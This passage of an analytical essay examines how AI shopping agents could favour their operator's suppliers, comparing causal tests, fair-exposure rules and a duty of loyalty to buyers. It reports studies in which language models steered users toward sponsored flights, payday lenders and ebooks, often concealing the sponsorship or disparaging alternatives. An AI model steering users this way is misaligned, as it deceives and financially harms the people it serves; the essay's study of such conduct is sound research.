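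A variable like course choice is what *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a "resolving variable", one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Haupt gives *Y′* this role. No calculation can justify that choice, because somebody has to judge that buyers' responses are a fair reason to rank one shop above another. They seem a fair reason when buyers prefer a shop because it packs well, but a more doubtful one when buyers choose it out of habit.

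Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that statistics on past decisions can't settle such questions in general, since two different causal stories can produce identical data, with discrimination in only one of them. A long sales log may fit both an agent that follows buyers' preferences and an agent that favours its owner. Telling them apart takes experiments or assumptions. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the analyst must also decide which imaginary worlds to compare. This is easier for shops than for people, because companies do change hands, but the analyst must still specify whether a shop sold by the operator would keep its name, staff and warehouse. If it kept them all, its keep rate might not change, in which case ownership would explain none of the gap.

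### Why matching visible features misleads

An obvious way to look for favouritism is to compare offers with the same price, rating and delivery time, and see whether the operator's own offers rank higher. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, call this "conditioning on observables". If the operator's offers rank higher because they are better packed, and the auditor's data leave out packing, the higher ranking will look like bias.

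Controlling for more features can hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders discriminated by refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. An analyst who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find no discrimination. An auditor who compares only offers with warehouse delivery could similarly miss favouritism.

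The outcome-based test needs no full list of features. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea for discrimination in general: if borrowers from one group repay more often than others, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard. Reimers and Waldfogel apply it to rankings by comparing offers that the platform put in the same place:

log(sales) = effect of place + effect of price + b·*A* + noise

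If b is negative, the operator's offers sell less than others at the same rank, so the ranking favored them. If b is positive, they sell more, so the ranking disadvantaged them.

Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two methods on simulated markets, each with 50 ranked products, about 16% of them the platform's own. They set the true bias and hid from the analyst one feature that affected sales. Matching on visible features gave the right answer in 78% of cases, and the outcome-based test did so in 98%. When there was no bias, matching was right only 13% of the time. But the simulation suits the outcome-based test, because in it the platform knows exactly what drives sales and a given rank helps every seller equally.

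With real data, an investigator could find bias for or against the same suppliers by choosing the test. Spotify's New Music Friday playlists from 2017 placed songs from the major record labels, which owned stakes in Spotify, 1.2 positions higher than the songs' visible characteristics warranted, which implies a bias in their favor. Yet major-label songs drew 44% more streams than other songs in the same position, which implies a bias against them.

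The outcome-based test has weaknesses too. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) point out in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* that affiliation may affect sales in ways other than through the recommendation. If the operator's shop has a one-click checkout and its rivals don't, its offers will sell better at any given position in the ranking, which could mask favouritism.

Averages can also mislead, a problem economists call inframarginality. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) imagine a bank that lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and those from another 64%, only because more of the first group are far above the 50% threshold. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper about LinkedIn, adds that an auditor often can't observe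 the spread of true quality that causes the problem.

An outcome-based test is especially likely to suggest favouritism wrongly when the agent names a single winner. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests, each with one offer from the operator's shop and one from an independent shop, and always picks the offer with the higher keep rate. In 40 cases the operator's offer wins by 91% to 90%, and in the other 60 the independent offer wins by 98% to 91%. Buyers then keep 91% of the operator's winning offers and 98% of the independents', so the test suggests favouritism towards the operator even though the agent chose the better offer every time.

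Gaebler and Goel suggest adding a simple comparison of how often each group gets a favourable decision. They prove that if one group's share of the candidates only rises or only falls as the chance of success rises, at least one of the two tests identifies the correct direction of bias, so the conclusion is sound when both tests agree. In the example, the operator's offers win less often, 40 times against 60, so the tests disagree and the evidence isn't enough to accuse the agent. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions about individuals, so applying it to contests between offers would require extending it.

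Haupt's example of an outcome comparison uses the Buy Box, the spot on an Amazon product page that makes one seller the default. The platform's offers get a 12% click-through rate in the box, and similar third-party offers get 10%. Haupt rightly says that this gap does not by itself prove self-preferencing, since buyers may like the platform's offers more. Haupt proposes assigning the box at random among offers with the same predicted outcome and treating any remaining positive gap as a sign of self-preferencing.

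That reading gets the sign wrong. If predictions are calibrated, the platform's offers and others with the same prediction should get clicks at the same rate. If the platform's offers get more, the prediction has underrated them, and a ranking that follows it will place them too low. Reimers and Waldfogel's test leads to the same conclusion, because offers that do better in the same position have met a higher standard to be placed there. A gap in clicks is evidence about buyers, so to find favouritism an auditor should compare how often the platform gives the box to its own offers and to others with the same prediction. The placement condition concerns this comparison.

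### Whether offer A may beat offer B

Under non-preferencing, the agent may prefer offer A for its higher keep rate only if the shop itself causes the difference. The raw keep rates can't show that. Suppose easy-going buyers keep 97% of kettles from either shop and fussy buyers keep 89%. If three-quarters of offer A's buyers are easy-going and only half of offer B's are, the keep rates are 95% and 93%, even though the shops don't differ. An operator could create this gap by sending easy-going buyers to its own shop.

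The best way to find out is to pick the shop at random for some buyers. By a standard calculation, about 2,200 buyers per shop would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Haupt suggests randomising a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%. At that rate the operator would need 44 million kettle purchases. It could randomise a larger share, or pool many products to estimate each shop's overall quality, which assumes that a shop's quality is similar across products.

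If the gap remains, the agent may send every buyer to offer A. If it disappears, the offers tie, and the agent can't use the operator's margin to choose between them. A small seller may never get a precise estimate. With four returns from 40 sales, offer C's true keep rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%.

The choice of outcome matters even more to offer C, which has the lowest keep rate and so loses if the agent predicts only whether buyers will keep the kettle. If the agent predicts purchases, C's £3 saving helps it, because buyers respond to price. Whoever chooses the outcome *Y* therefore has much influence over which offer wins.

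### What a prediction can carry with it

An accurate prediction can still reward past favouritism. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) explains that position bias skews the data used to train the next ranking model. A system that ranks by popularity can promote worse items over better ones, according to *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023). *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that new models trained on recent clicks couldn't beat the existing one, because those clicks came mostly from items it had already ranked highly. Pinterest's engineers solved the problem by showing unranked results in random order to a small share of traffic and training new models on the data from that traffic.

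Randomising placement removes the effect of an offer's current position, but not the advantages a shop has gained from years of good placement, such as thousands of reviews and a familiar name. Buyers respond to these, so α is positive and a calibrated prediction preserves the advantage. In a survey of 300 British online shoppers by Jürgensmeier and Skiera, only 9% said that the seller's identity influenced their choice independently of the seller's quality. People don't always know what influences them, but if these answers are accurate, a large α should arouse suspicion.

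Predicted purchases can also reflect persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an ebook through either a search page or an AI assistant. They made a random fifth of the books sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search page, which ranked those books higher, and 61.2% of the time with an assistant told to promote them. The sponsored books were no better on average, so a model trained on these purchases would count the effect of the assistant's persuasion as reader preference.

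Non-preferencing would catch this only if *R* includes how the assistant describes each book. If *R* is only the order of the books, the assistant is allowed to rank the sponsored ones first because their predicted sales are higher. If *R* also includes the descriptions, the assistant must predict how the same sales talk would affect sales of an unsponsored book. The talk would presumably work about as well there, so the assistant has no permitted reason to reserve it for sponsors. *R* therefore needs to include an agent's wording.

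The agent's questions can also skew the prediction. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) told one model to ask a simulated shopper about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's. A second model, which didn't know who the sponsor was, then chose a product. It picked the sponsored one in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40% after a neutral question. Telling the first model only that the platform would profit changed nothing, and the shoppers weren't real, so the test shows that this skew is possible, not how common it is. The second model could still satisfy all three of Haupt's conditions, because a prediction can be calibrated to the answers the agent has even if the agent never asked about something the buyer values.

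More generally, clicks and purchases are often a crude proxy for what users gain. Besbes and Kanoria (2024) show mathematically in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that systems built to maximise clicks and purchases can serve users much worse than those systems could. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a growing body of research that rejects behaviour as the sole measure of satisfaction.

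### When the agent does the buying

Haupt writes that the framework "applies verbatim" to AI agents. *A* records whether a merchant, an offer or a step in the agent's plan is affiliated with the operator, and *R* is the solution the agent proposes. The framework improves on rules written for ranked lists because it also covers which merchants the agent considers and which pages it opens, and an agent fails if it shows favouritism at any one stage.

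The difficulty is with *Y*. For agents, Haupt describes *Y′* as a prediction of "user utility or success", but the formal part of the paper accepts any user action, such as a click or a purchase. That works reasonably well for an agent that only advises, because the buyer still decides. When the agent itself makes the purchase, the purchase no longer shows how the buyer responded.

The definition then fails if *Y* is the purchase. Haupt doesn't discuss this problem, which is inferred here from the conditions. An offer sells if and only if the agent picks it, so the calibrated prediction is 1 for "picked" and 0 for "not picked", however good or bad the kettle is. Because all offers now have the same predictions, the placement condition reduces to Aᵢ ⊥⊥ Rᵢ | Cᵢ. The operator's shop would have to win exactly as often as an independent shop facing the same rivals, even if its kettles were better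 or cheaper, although the definition was meant to let quality count.

The outcome therefore has to be something the buyer does or reports. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) lists measures that researchers have tried in recommendation systems, including surveys about single items, "show me less of this" buttons and whether users come back. For a delegated purchase the main candidates are these:

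| Outcome | In its favour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before payment | The buyer can still refuse | It depends on how the agent describes the offer, and buyers may approve without looking |
| Keeping or returning the goods | Shops already record it | It penalises shops that make returns easy, as offer B's may |
| Satisfaction some weeks later | It is closest to the benefit itself | Few buyers may answer, and the operator would probably run the survey |
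| Using the agent again | It is a real choice by the buyer | It reveals little about any one supplier |

No measure is good enough alone, but even an imperfect one can expose favouritism. Salvi and colleagues offered every participant a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, although about 5% of those in the persuasion groups switched to the cash after learning which books were sponsored. An auditor who looked only at keep rates might conclude that the sales talk did no harm. Under non-preferencing, the same figures would count against the assistant. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so readers had no more reason to keep those than any others, and the assistant couldn't justify pushing them by a higher predicted keep rate.

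## The view that suppliers should get a fair share of exposure

Under non-preferencing, an agent may send every kettle sale to A if buyers really are more likely to keep A's kettle. B then sells nothing, even though buyers are almost as likely to keep its kettle. Supporters of the third view consider this unfair regardless of how the agent chose, because they judge neutrality by the exposure each supplier gets over many requests.

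Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, treat searchers' attention as a resource that a ranking distributes. They borrow from economics and psychology the principle of equity, which holds that people should receive in proportion to what they contribute. On this view, the buyer's response counts as merit that entitles a supplier to exposure, a bigger role than it has for Haupt, who uses it only to decide which offers are similar.

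### Exposure in proportion to merit

In a list of results, an offer's exposure depends on its place and on how many people look that far down. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define it as

Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · vⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that offer i appears in place j, and vⱼ is the share of users who look at that place. A common assumption is that vⱼ is proportional to 1/log₂(1 + j), so second place gets 63% as much attention as first and third place gets 50%. If uᵢ is the merit of offer i, the ranking is fair when, for every pair of offers i and k,

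Exposureᵢ / uᵢ = Exposureₖ / uₖ

Singh and Joachims write this condition for groups, such as the products of two manufacturers, but a group can be a single offer.

One fixed list rarely satisfies the condition, so the system picks a list at random. With keep rates as merit, an agent could show the order A, B, C to 38% of buyers, B, C, A to 33%, and C, A, B to 29%. Random selection can't always satisfy the condition either. In a list of two, first place gets only 1.58 times the exposure of second, so an offer with twice the merit of its rival can never get its full share. An agent that names a single winner doesn't have this problem, because an offer's exposure is its chance of being chosen.

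Biega and colleagues use a running account instead of a lottery. If aᵢₜ is the attention that offer i gets in request t, and uᵢₜ is its merit for that request, they require that

Σₜ aᵢₜ / Σₜ uᵢₜ = Σₜ aₖₜ / Σₜ uₖₜ

An agent that buys one kettle at a time can meet this standard by always choosing the seller furthest behind its fair share of sales. The first sale goes to A, the second to B and the third to C, and the cycle repeats with small corrections. After 278 sales, A has had 95, B 93 and C 90, exactly in proportion to their keep rates. Reaching fair shares takes longer in a market with many sellers. When Biega and colleagues applied their method to 3,944 Airbnb listings in Boston, and assumed that the top listing got all the attention, the listings came close to their fair shares only about once every 3,944 rankings.

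### What each kettle seller gets

The table compares four rules, assuming that sales follow exposure. Shares are rounded.

| Rule | A | B | C | Returns per 1,000 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy the offer with the highest keep rate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Show a fixed list with the logarithmic discount | 47% | 30% | 23% | 68 |
| Choose at random in proportion to keep rates | 34% | 33% | 32% | 73 |
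| Give equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 73 |

Choosing in proportion to merit is fairer to sellers, but it lowers the share of kettles that buyers keep from 95% to about 92.7%. However, the one-third of buyers who get C each save £3.

Proportional shares are almost equal here because the keep rates are so close. They would be much less equal if the agent scored merit as 1 divided by a kettle's return rate. With return rates of 5%, 7% and 10%, the shares would be 45%, 32% and 23%. Both scores use the same facts, and the definition favours neither. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) objects that any such link between merit and exposure is arbitrary. It proposes judging a ranking by its impact on each item, for example by whether one item would do better with another's treatment. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) notes that some researchers measure merit by the size of a supplier's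 catalogue, and that the verdict on a system can depend on which principle the evaluator uses.

### How a small gap becomes a total one

The best argument for sharing exposure is that rankings magnify small differences. Singh and Joachims imagine six job applicants, three men whom employers find relevant 80%, 79% and 78% of the time, and three women whom they find relevant 77%, 76% and 75% of the time. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. With a logarithmic discount for lower positions, the women then get 45% less exposure, although they are only three percentage points less relevant on average. The paper puts the loss at 30%, but its formula gives 45%. In a nearly identical example, giving both groups equal exposure lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by only 0.4%.

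An agent that buys a single product magnifies differences even more, turning A's lead of two percentage points over B into a lead of 100 points in sales. The lead can also reinforce itself, since sales bring reviews and reviews bring more sales.

A shop's claim to fairness is less clear than a job applicant's. Singh and Joachims say that books in a library probably shouldn't have strong rights against a reader who is trying to find one of them. A kettle shop falls between a book and an applicant, because people's livelihoods depend on it but they chose to compete for customers. If the shop's claim is weak, it may justify breaking ties in the shop's favour but not giving buyers a worse product.

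### The buyer who wants the best kettle

A buyer who asks for the best kettle wants the agent to pick it, not to draw one at random. The random draw seems to do little harm in the example only because all three kettles are good. Suppose the agent also finds ten poor kettles, each kept by only 45% of the people who buy it. Proportional choice would give those ten 62% of sales, and the share of kettles that buyers keep would fall to 63%. This is a serious defect in an agent that searches the whole web.

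Defenders can reply that the agent should randomise only among near-ties. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes giving items of the same relevance equal expected exposure, so poor kettles stay at the bottom. Biega and colleagues get a similar result by setting a minimum quality for each ranking. At the strictest setting, their system reorders only exact ties. A floor of 95% of the best possible quality would let B take turns with A but exclude C.

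*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of remedy on language models choosing between online services that do the same job, such as weather forecasts from five providers. Without it, the seven models chose so unevenly that 25% to 37% of choices would have had to move to make the providers' shares equal. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, helped only modestly. The researchers therefore had a small model list the services able to handle each request, then picked one at random. Of the services listed, 99.6% could do the job, and the shares became much more even. But the small model left out 11% of the suitable services, and 23% when only two were suitable, so the random pick doesn't help a provider that the model regularly omits.

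Kettles also differ by degree, so someone has to decide how close offers must be to count as tied. If the limit is two percentage points, A and B split the sales, C gets none, and 60 buyers in a thousand return their kettle. If it is five points, all three share the sales equally and 73 in a thousand return it. An offer just outside the limit still gets no sales because of a small gap, which is what this view was meant to prevent.

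### When merit is uncertain

Agents only ever have estimates of merit. This might seem to undermine a rule based on merit, but Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, make it the main reason to randomise. If two products have ten reviews each and average 3.9 and 3.8 stars, nobody really knows which is better, so always putting the first one on top is unfair to the second. For an agent that picks one offer, their rule is

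P(agent chooses i) ≥ φ · P(i is the best offer)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the rule is. An agent can meet the strictest version, φ = 1, through Thompson sampling. For each offer it draws a keep rate at random, with rates that fit the evidence better being more likely, and then it picks the offer with the highest draw.

Suppose A and B have sold 100 kettles each, and buyers kept 95 of A's and 93 of B's. If every keep rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 72% chance that A is better, so A gets 72% of the sales and B gets 28%. After 2,000 sales each at the same rates, A gets more than 99%. B's share under this lottery therefore shrinks as evidence comes in, whereas under proportional exposure it would stay the same. The lottery also depends only on which offer is better, so it gives the same shares whether the agent scores keep rates or return rates. But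 it protects B only while the agent is unsure which offer is better, so it gives up most of the original view for someone who thinks a good second-best shop deserves a living from its sales.

The measured losses from fair ranking are small, though the evidence comes from ranked lists. On film ratings, Singh and colleagues found that full fairness usually lowered ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by 2% at most. They also tested a research paper recommender at a 2020 conference, giving 213 people an ordinary ranking and 248 a fair one. The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure, and no measure of engagement changed significantly. But the average number of abstracts each person read fell from 3.7 to 2.7, and the sample was too small to show whether that was chance. Users also browsed about 54 papers each, so they could still find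 a good paper that the lottery had moved down, but a buyer whose agent orders one kettle doesn't get that second chance.

### Suppliers without a record

A new shop has no sales, so an agent that relies on past results may never choose it, leaving it without a record. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents, running models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. A carrier that no agent chose got no reviews. Prices partly solved the problem. When a busy carrier's price jumped, the agents tried cheap carriers without ratings, and those carriers' ratings came to match their true quality within the 30 days.

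That solution depends on carriers running out of trucks. A kettle shop can often sell another thousand kettles at the same price, so its new rivals may wait much longer. The paper also advises freight platforms to expect little from shuffling the order in which an agent reads carriers' offers, which is a much weaker remedy than making the final choice random.

Thompson sampling automatically gives newcomers a chance, but it can give them too many sales. If the agent treats every keep rate as equally likely for an unknown shop, one newcomer competing with A would start with about 6% of sales. Ten newcomers would start with 44% between them, and many of their kettles might be bad. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this kind of loss, because it gives whoever runs the ranking a reason to learn more about unfamiliar candidates. The agent's operator could inspect the shops or check their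 records elsewhere. Until it does, much of the harm falls on buyers.

A cap on exploration limits the damage. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 kettle purchases a month and sends 1% of them to a newcomer. After a month the newcomer has made 100 sales, enough for a rough estimate of its keep rate. If that rate turns out to be 85%, the trial has caused about ten extra returns in 10,000 purchases. That seems acceptable for a chance to find a better shop, and the random sales also provide data for calibrating the predictions used in non-preferencing. But if 50 newcomers are tried one at a time, the last waits more than four years. The operator could shorten the wait by offering buyers a discount to volunteer for trials, which would also avoid experimenting on the people the agent is supposed to serve without their consent.

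### Checking the shares

Outsiders can check exposure from totals, without knowing why the agent made any particular choice. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody can verify a lottery from a single decision, but that statistics can be used to check a repeated one. If an agent chose in proportion to keep rates, A would win ten requests in a row only about once in 46,000 sets of ten. The tester may need many accounts, because Singh and Joachims recommend showing a user the same result each time they repeat a query.

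Totals can also hide favouritism. An operator could give its own shop exactly 34% of the orders but make sure they included every hotel order for 50 kettles. An auditor would need to compare shares by value and by type of buyer as well as by number of orders.

### Copies and fake shops

Sharing exposure also rewards suppliers for listing the same product more than once. If A's shop lists its kettle under three names, proportional choice gives it 61% of the sales instead of 34%, and B's share falls to 20%. Shin, Lee and Ok proved in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) that a standard exploration method has the same flaw. It tries every new listing some number of times, so a supplier always gains by adding copies.

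Their remedy is to choose the supplier first and then choose among that supplier's offers, so copies compete only with each other. The algorithm scores each supplier by its average success so far plus a bonus, which is larger for suppliers the algorithm has tried less often, and picks the supplier with the highest score. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (2023) later proved that this method can fail when suppliers know only roughly how good their own products are, and gave conditions under which another algorithm works.

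Sharing exposure by supplier leaves open whether a shop that sells fifty kettles should get more than a shop that sells one. Biega and colleagues note that adding up merit across a company's products gives bigger organisations more exposure, and they leave policymakers to decide whether that is fair. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) instead aims to give each provider an equal chance of exposure, which makes it more profitable for a company to split in two.

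The remedy of Shin and colleagues also works only if the agent knows who owns each offer. Otherwise, a seller who registers three companies can still collect three shares of exposure. To prevent this, an operator would have to look for shared owners, bank accounts and returns addresses, and the agent would have to use the findings. An identity-blind agent is not allowed to use them.

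## The view that the agent owes loyalty to the buyer, not neutrality to suppliers

When an agent shares sales among the three kettle shops, buyers return more kettles. Supporters of the fourth view think an agent shouldn't make buyers worse off in order to spread sales, because it works for the buyer. Someone who helps a friend shop doesn't worry about whether every shop in town gets its share of customers. Supporters think the agent should be partial in the same way, and choose whichever offer best suits the person it is shopping for.

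On this view, fairness to suppliers matters only when it serves the buyer. It sometimes does, because small sellers keep prices down and an agent that overlooks them will miss bargains. But if an agent chooses a worse product to keep a small seller in business, today's buyer is left with that product, while the benefit goes mostly to future buyers. An agent loyal to one buyer has no reason to make that choice, even if everyone would gain if all agents made it. Supporters can reply that protecting competition is a job for regulators.

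An agent loyal to the buyer should recommend different suppliers to different buyers. A buyer who cares most about price should get C, and a buyer who dreads returns should get A. If a buyer who returns a kettle gets a replacement at the same price, C's £3 saving outweighs its extra one-in-twenty chance of a return unless the buyer values avoiding a return at more than £60 (£3 ÷ 0.05). Few people would pay £60 to avoid posting back a £30 kettle, so an agent that sent most buyers to A would need some other reason, such as A's kettle being nicer to use.

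### What the law expects of a representative

American and British law generally imposes a duty of loyalty on a person who acts for another, such as a company's purchasing manager. The representative must act for the client's benefit, keep the client's secrets, and take no money from the other side without the client's informed consent. A representative who takes a secret commission usually has to hand it over to the client, even if the client got a good deal, partly because courts don't want to work out what would have happened without the commission.

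According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), chatbots currently have no duty of loyalty to their users. The paper proposes treating them as fiduciaries, the legal term for those who must put someone else's interests first. The operator would have to disclose any conflict of interest, remove it, or have the chatbot decline to help. The paper compares the role to that of a child's guardian, who must act in the child's best interests, though few people expect guardians to be perfect.

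Stockbrokers have a more specific duty, called best execution. The same share trades in several places at slightly different prices, and clients can't watch them all. In the United States, a broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the client's price is as favourable as conditions allow. In the European Union, brokers must also consider costs, speed and the likelihood that the trade will go through, although for retail clients the main measure is the total they pay or receive. Both systems require brokers to follow a sound process and check its results, but neither guarantees the best price on every trade.

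One share in a company is as good as another, so a client can check whether a broker met the duty of best execution by comparing prices. The duty also applies well to A and B, which sell the same kettle. If B cut its price to £25 with the same delivery, an agent's decision to keep buying from A would be hard to justify. The duty is harder to apply to C, which sells a different kettle, because which kettle is best depends on the buyer.

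AI companies might object that nobody can build loyalty into a system that its own makers don't fully understand. The Capitol Forum, in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, replies that if companies can't ensure their agents act in good faith, that is an argument against deploying them. This goes too far, since nobody can directly observe a human broker's motives either. The law instead regulates what might tempt the broker, such as payments from the other side, and an operator can refuse those payments even if it understands little about its model. Sally Hubbard would accept a weaker rule. According to Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, her report asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when they don't.

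### Where loyalty and neutrality part

Loyalty and neutrality both forbid an agent to steer buyers in return for payment. They differ in other cases:

| Situation | A loyal agent | A neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| A's shop pays a fee and B's doesn't | Ignores the fee | Ignores the fee |
| The buyer cares only about price | Always picks C | May pick C under the first two views, but the third gives A and B some of these sales |
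| The buyer boycotts A's owner | Never picks A | Can't obey if it must be identity-blind |
| A and B suit the buyer equally | May always pick A, on a lenient reading | Needs a tie-break that doesn't favour the operator |

The boycott exposes a flaw in identity-blindness, because an agent can obey "Nothing from that company" only by reading suppliers' names. The obvious repair is an exception for buyers who mention a supplier, like the one in the European Commission's proposal on travel booking. Haupt's non-preferencing needs no exception, provided the agent predicts each buyer's response separately, because it would then predict that this buyer would refuse supplier A.

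The disagreement over ties matters more to suppliers. If A and B suit buyers equally, the agent can send a million sales to A without harming any buyer, even if the operator keeps the margin. A lenient duty of loyalty would allow this, but the strict rule on secret profits probably wouldn't, because it applies even when the client loses nothing. Under the lenient version, B's owner would lose every such sale and could not complain that the agent had failed any buyer.

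An agent can also treat suppliers evenly and still be disloyal to the buyer. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can infer how much a buyer would pay from how the agent describes the buyer, even if the agent never mentions a figure. If all three kettle shops raised their prices in response, the agent would have favoured none of them, but the buyer would pay more.

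### Flights at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when the operator's interests conflict with the buyer's. They had 23 models from seven families act as flight-booking assistants. They told the models that the company earned a commission from certain airlines, and encouraged but didn't order them to favour those airlines. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

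In the simplest test, the model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

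In another test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, stopovers or flight times. But when models brought up a sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and Grok nearly always described that flight more favourably than the one the customer requested. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the descriptions, so these figures are somewhat approximate.

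The models did worst when customers in financial trouble asked for advice. The researchers told ten models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. But Claude failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time when it brought up a sponsored flight, so a model that is loyal to the user in one respect can be disloyal in another.

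The View from the Wing blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the researchers treated the cheapest flight as the best one, when a traveller might pay extra for a better airline. Random sponsorship mostly answers this objection, because the better airline was as likely to be the cheap one as the expensive one. On average, sponsored flights therefore offered nothing extra for nearly double the price. The post's other objection, that the models were just following instructions, is stronger. The size of the commission had no consistent effect on most models, which suggests that they were responding to the hint and not weighing up the company's profit. The study therefore shows what an operator could get with a mild hint, but not that any operator gives one. The same hint produced very different results in different models, so the choice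 of model affects how well the buyer fares.

Buyers can defend themselves with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the sponsorship effect in all of them, except for harmful products. This defence probably works only for someone who knows to use it and reads the reply, so it wouldn't protect a buyer who lets an agent choose and pay for a present on its own. Operators can also tell a model to serve only the customer. This worked to some extent for most models in Wu and colleagues' study, but even then GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

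### Faint praise for the alternatives

In the first of their two ebook experiments, Salvi and colleagues also tested whether the chat format or the sales talk had raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 22.4% with the search page to 61.2%. They gave another group an assistant that put the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of this group chose a sponsored one. This wasn't significantly more than with the search page, so the sales talk caused most of the increase.

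The second experiment varied how open the assistant was about promoting books. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% of people still chose one, and the fall from 61.2% could be due to chance. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intentions, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% noticed any bias.

The assistants rarely made things up, but they wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and were 55 percentage points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored one. Conversations in which the assistant criticized the alternatives were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice, though this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. In the kettle example, an agent might point out that C's lid feels loose and not mention that A is noisy. A human adviser who did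 this for money would be breaking the duty of loyalty, even if every statement were true and the kettles were listed in a fair order.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used, including Claude Opus 4.5, which Wu and colleagues had found unusually restrained. The results probably differ because Wu's team only hinted that the model should steer buyers, while Salvi's team directly instructed it to. That would mean a model's own restraint offers buyers little protection from an operator determined to steer them. But Salvi's experiment had only about 80 people per model in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference between models. It also covered only one session of choosing a cheap ebook, and people may be harder to sway when they are buying a laptop.

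### What operators promise

*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced ads in ChatGPT and set out OpenAI's principles for them. The main one for suppliers is "answer independence", which means that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says it optimises those answers for what is most helpful to the user. Ads appear separately, with a label. OpenAI repeated this when it began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, and again as it expanded to other countries, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only users of the free and cheapest paid plans see the ads.

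ChatGPT's advertising has grown quickly since then, reaching 31 European markets in August, and ads are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the programme covers 89 countries and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. It also says that one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation and finds matching ads. This separation supports the promise, but it can't rule out slower influences, such as a decision to train the model to talk more about products.

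In September, OpenAI also began testing "Sponsored Agents", which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Someone could discuss kettles with ChatGPT, click on an ad, and continue the discussion with an agent whose sponsor wants to sell them A.

The promise about ads doesn't settle how ChatGPT orders the merchants selling a product. OpenAI has changed its account of this several times. Search Engine Land reported that the order at first came mainly from outside data providers, and that ChatGPT did not re-rank merchants by price, shipping or returns policy. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it listed the factors as availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether the merchant had enabled Instant Checkout, according to Value the Markets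 in *OpenAI's ChatGPT now lets users buy from Etsy, Shopify*. OpenAI said it included Instant Checkout to improve the user's experience, and an easy checkout is convenient. But merchants paid OpenAI a fee on Instant Checkout sales, so if two merchants were otherwise tied, ChatGPT could favor the one whose sales earned OpenAI a fee.

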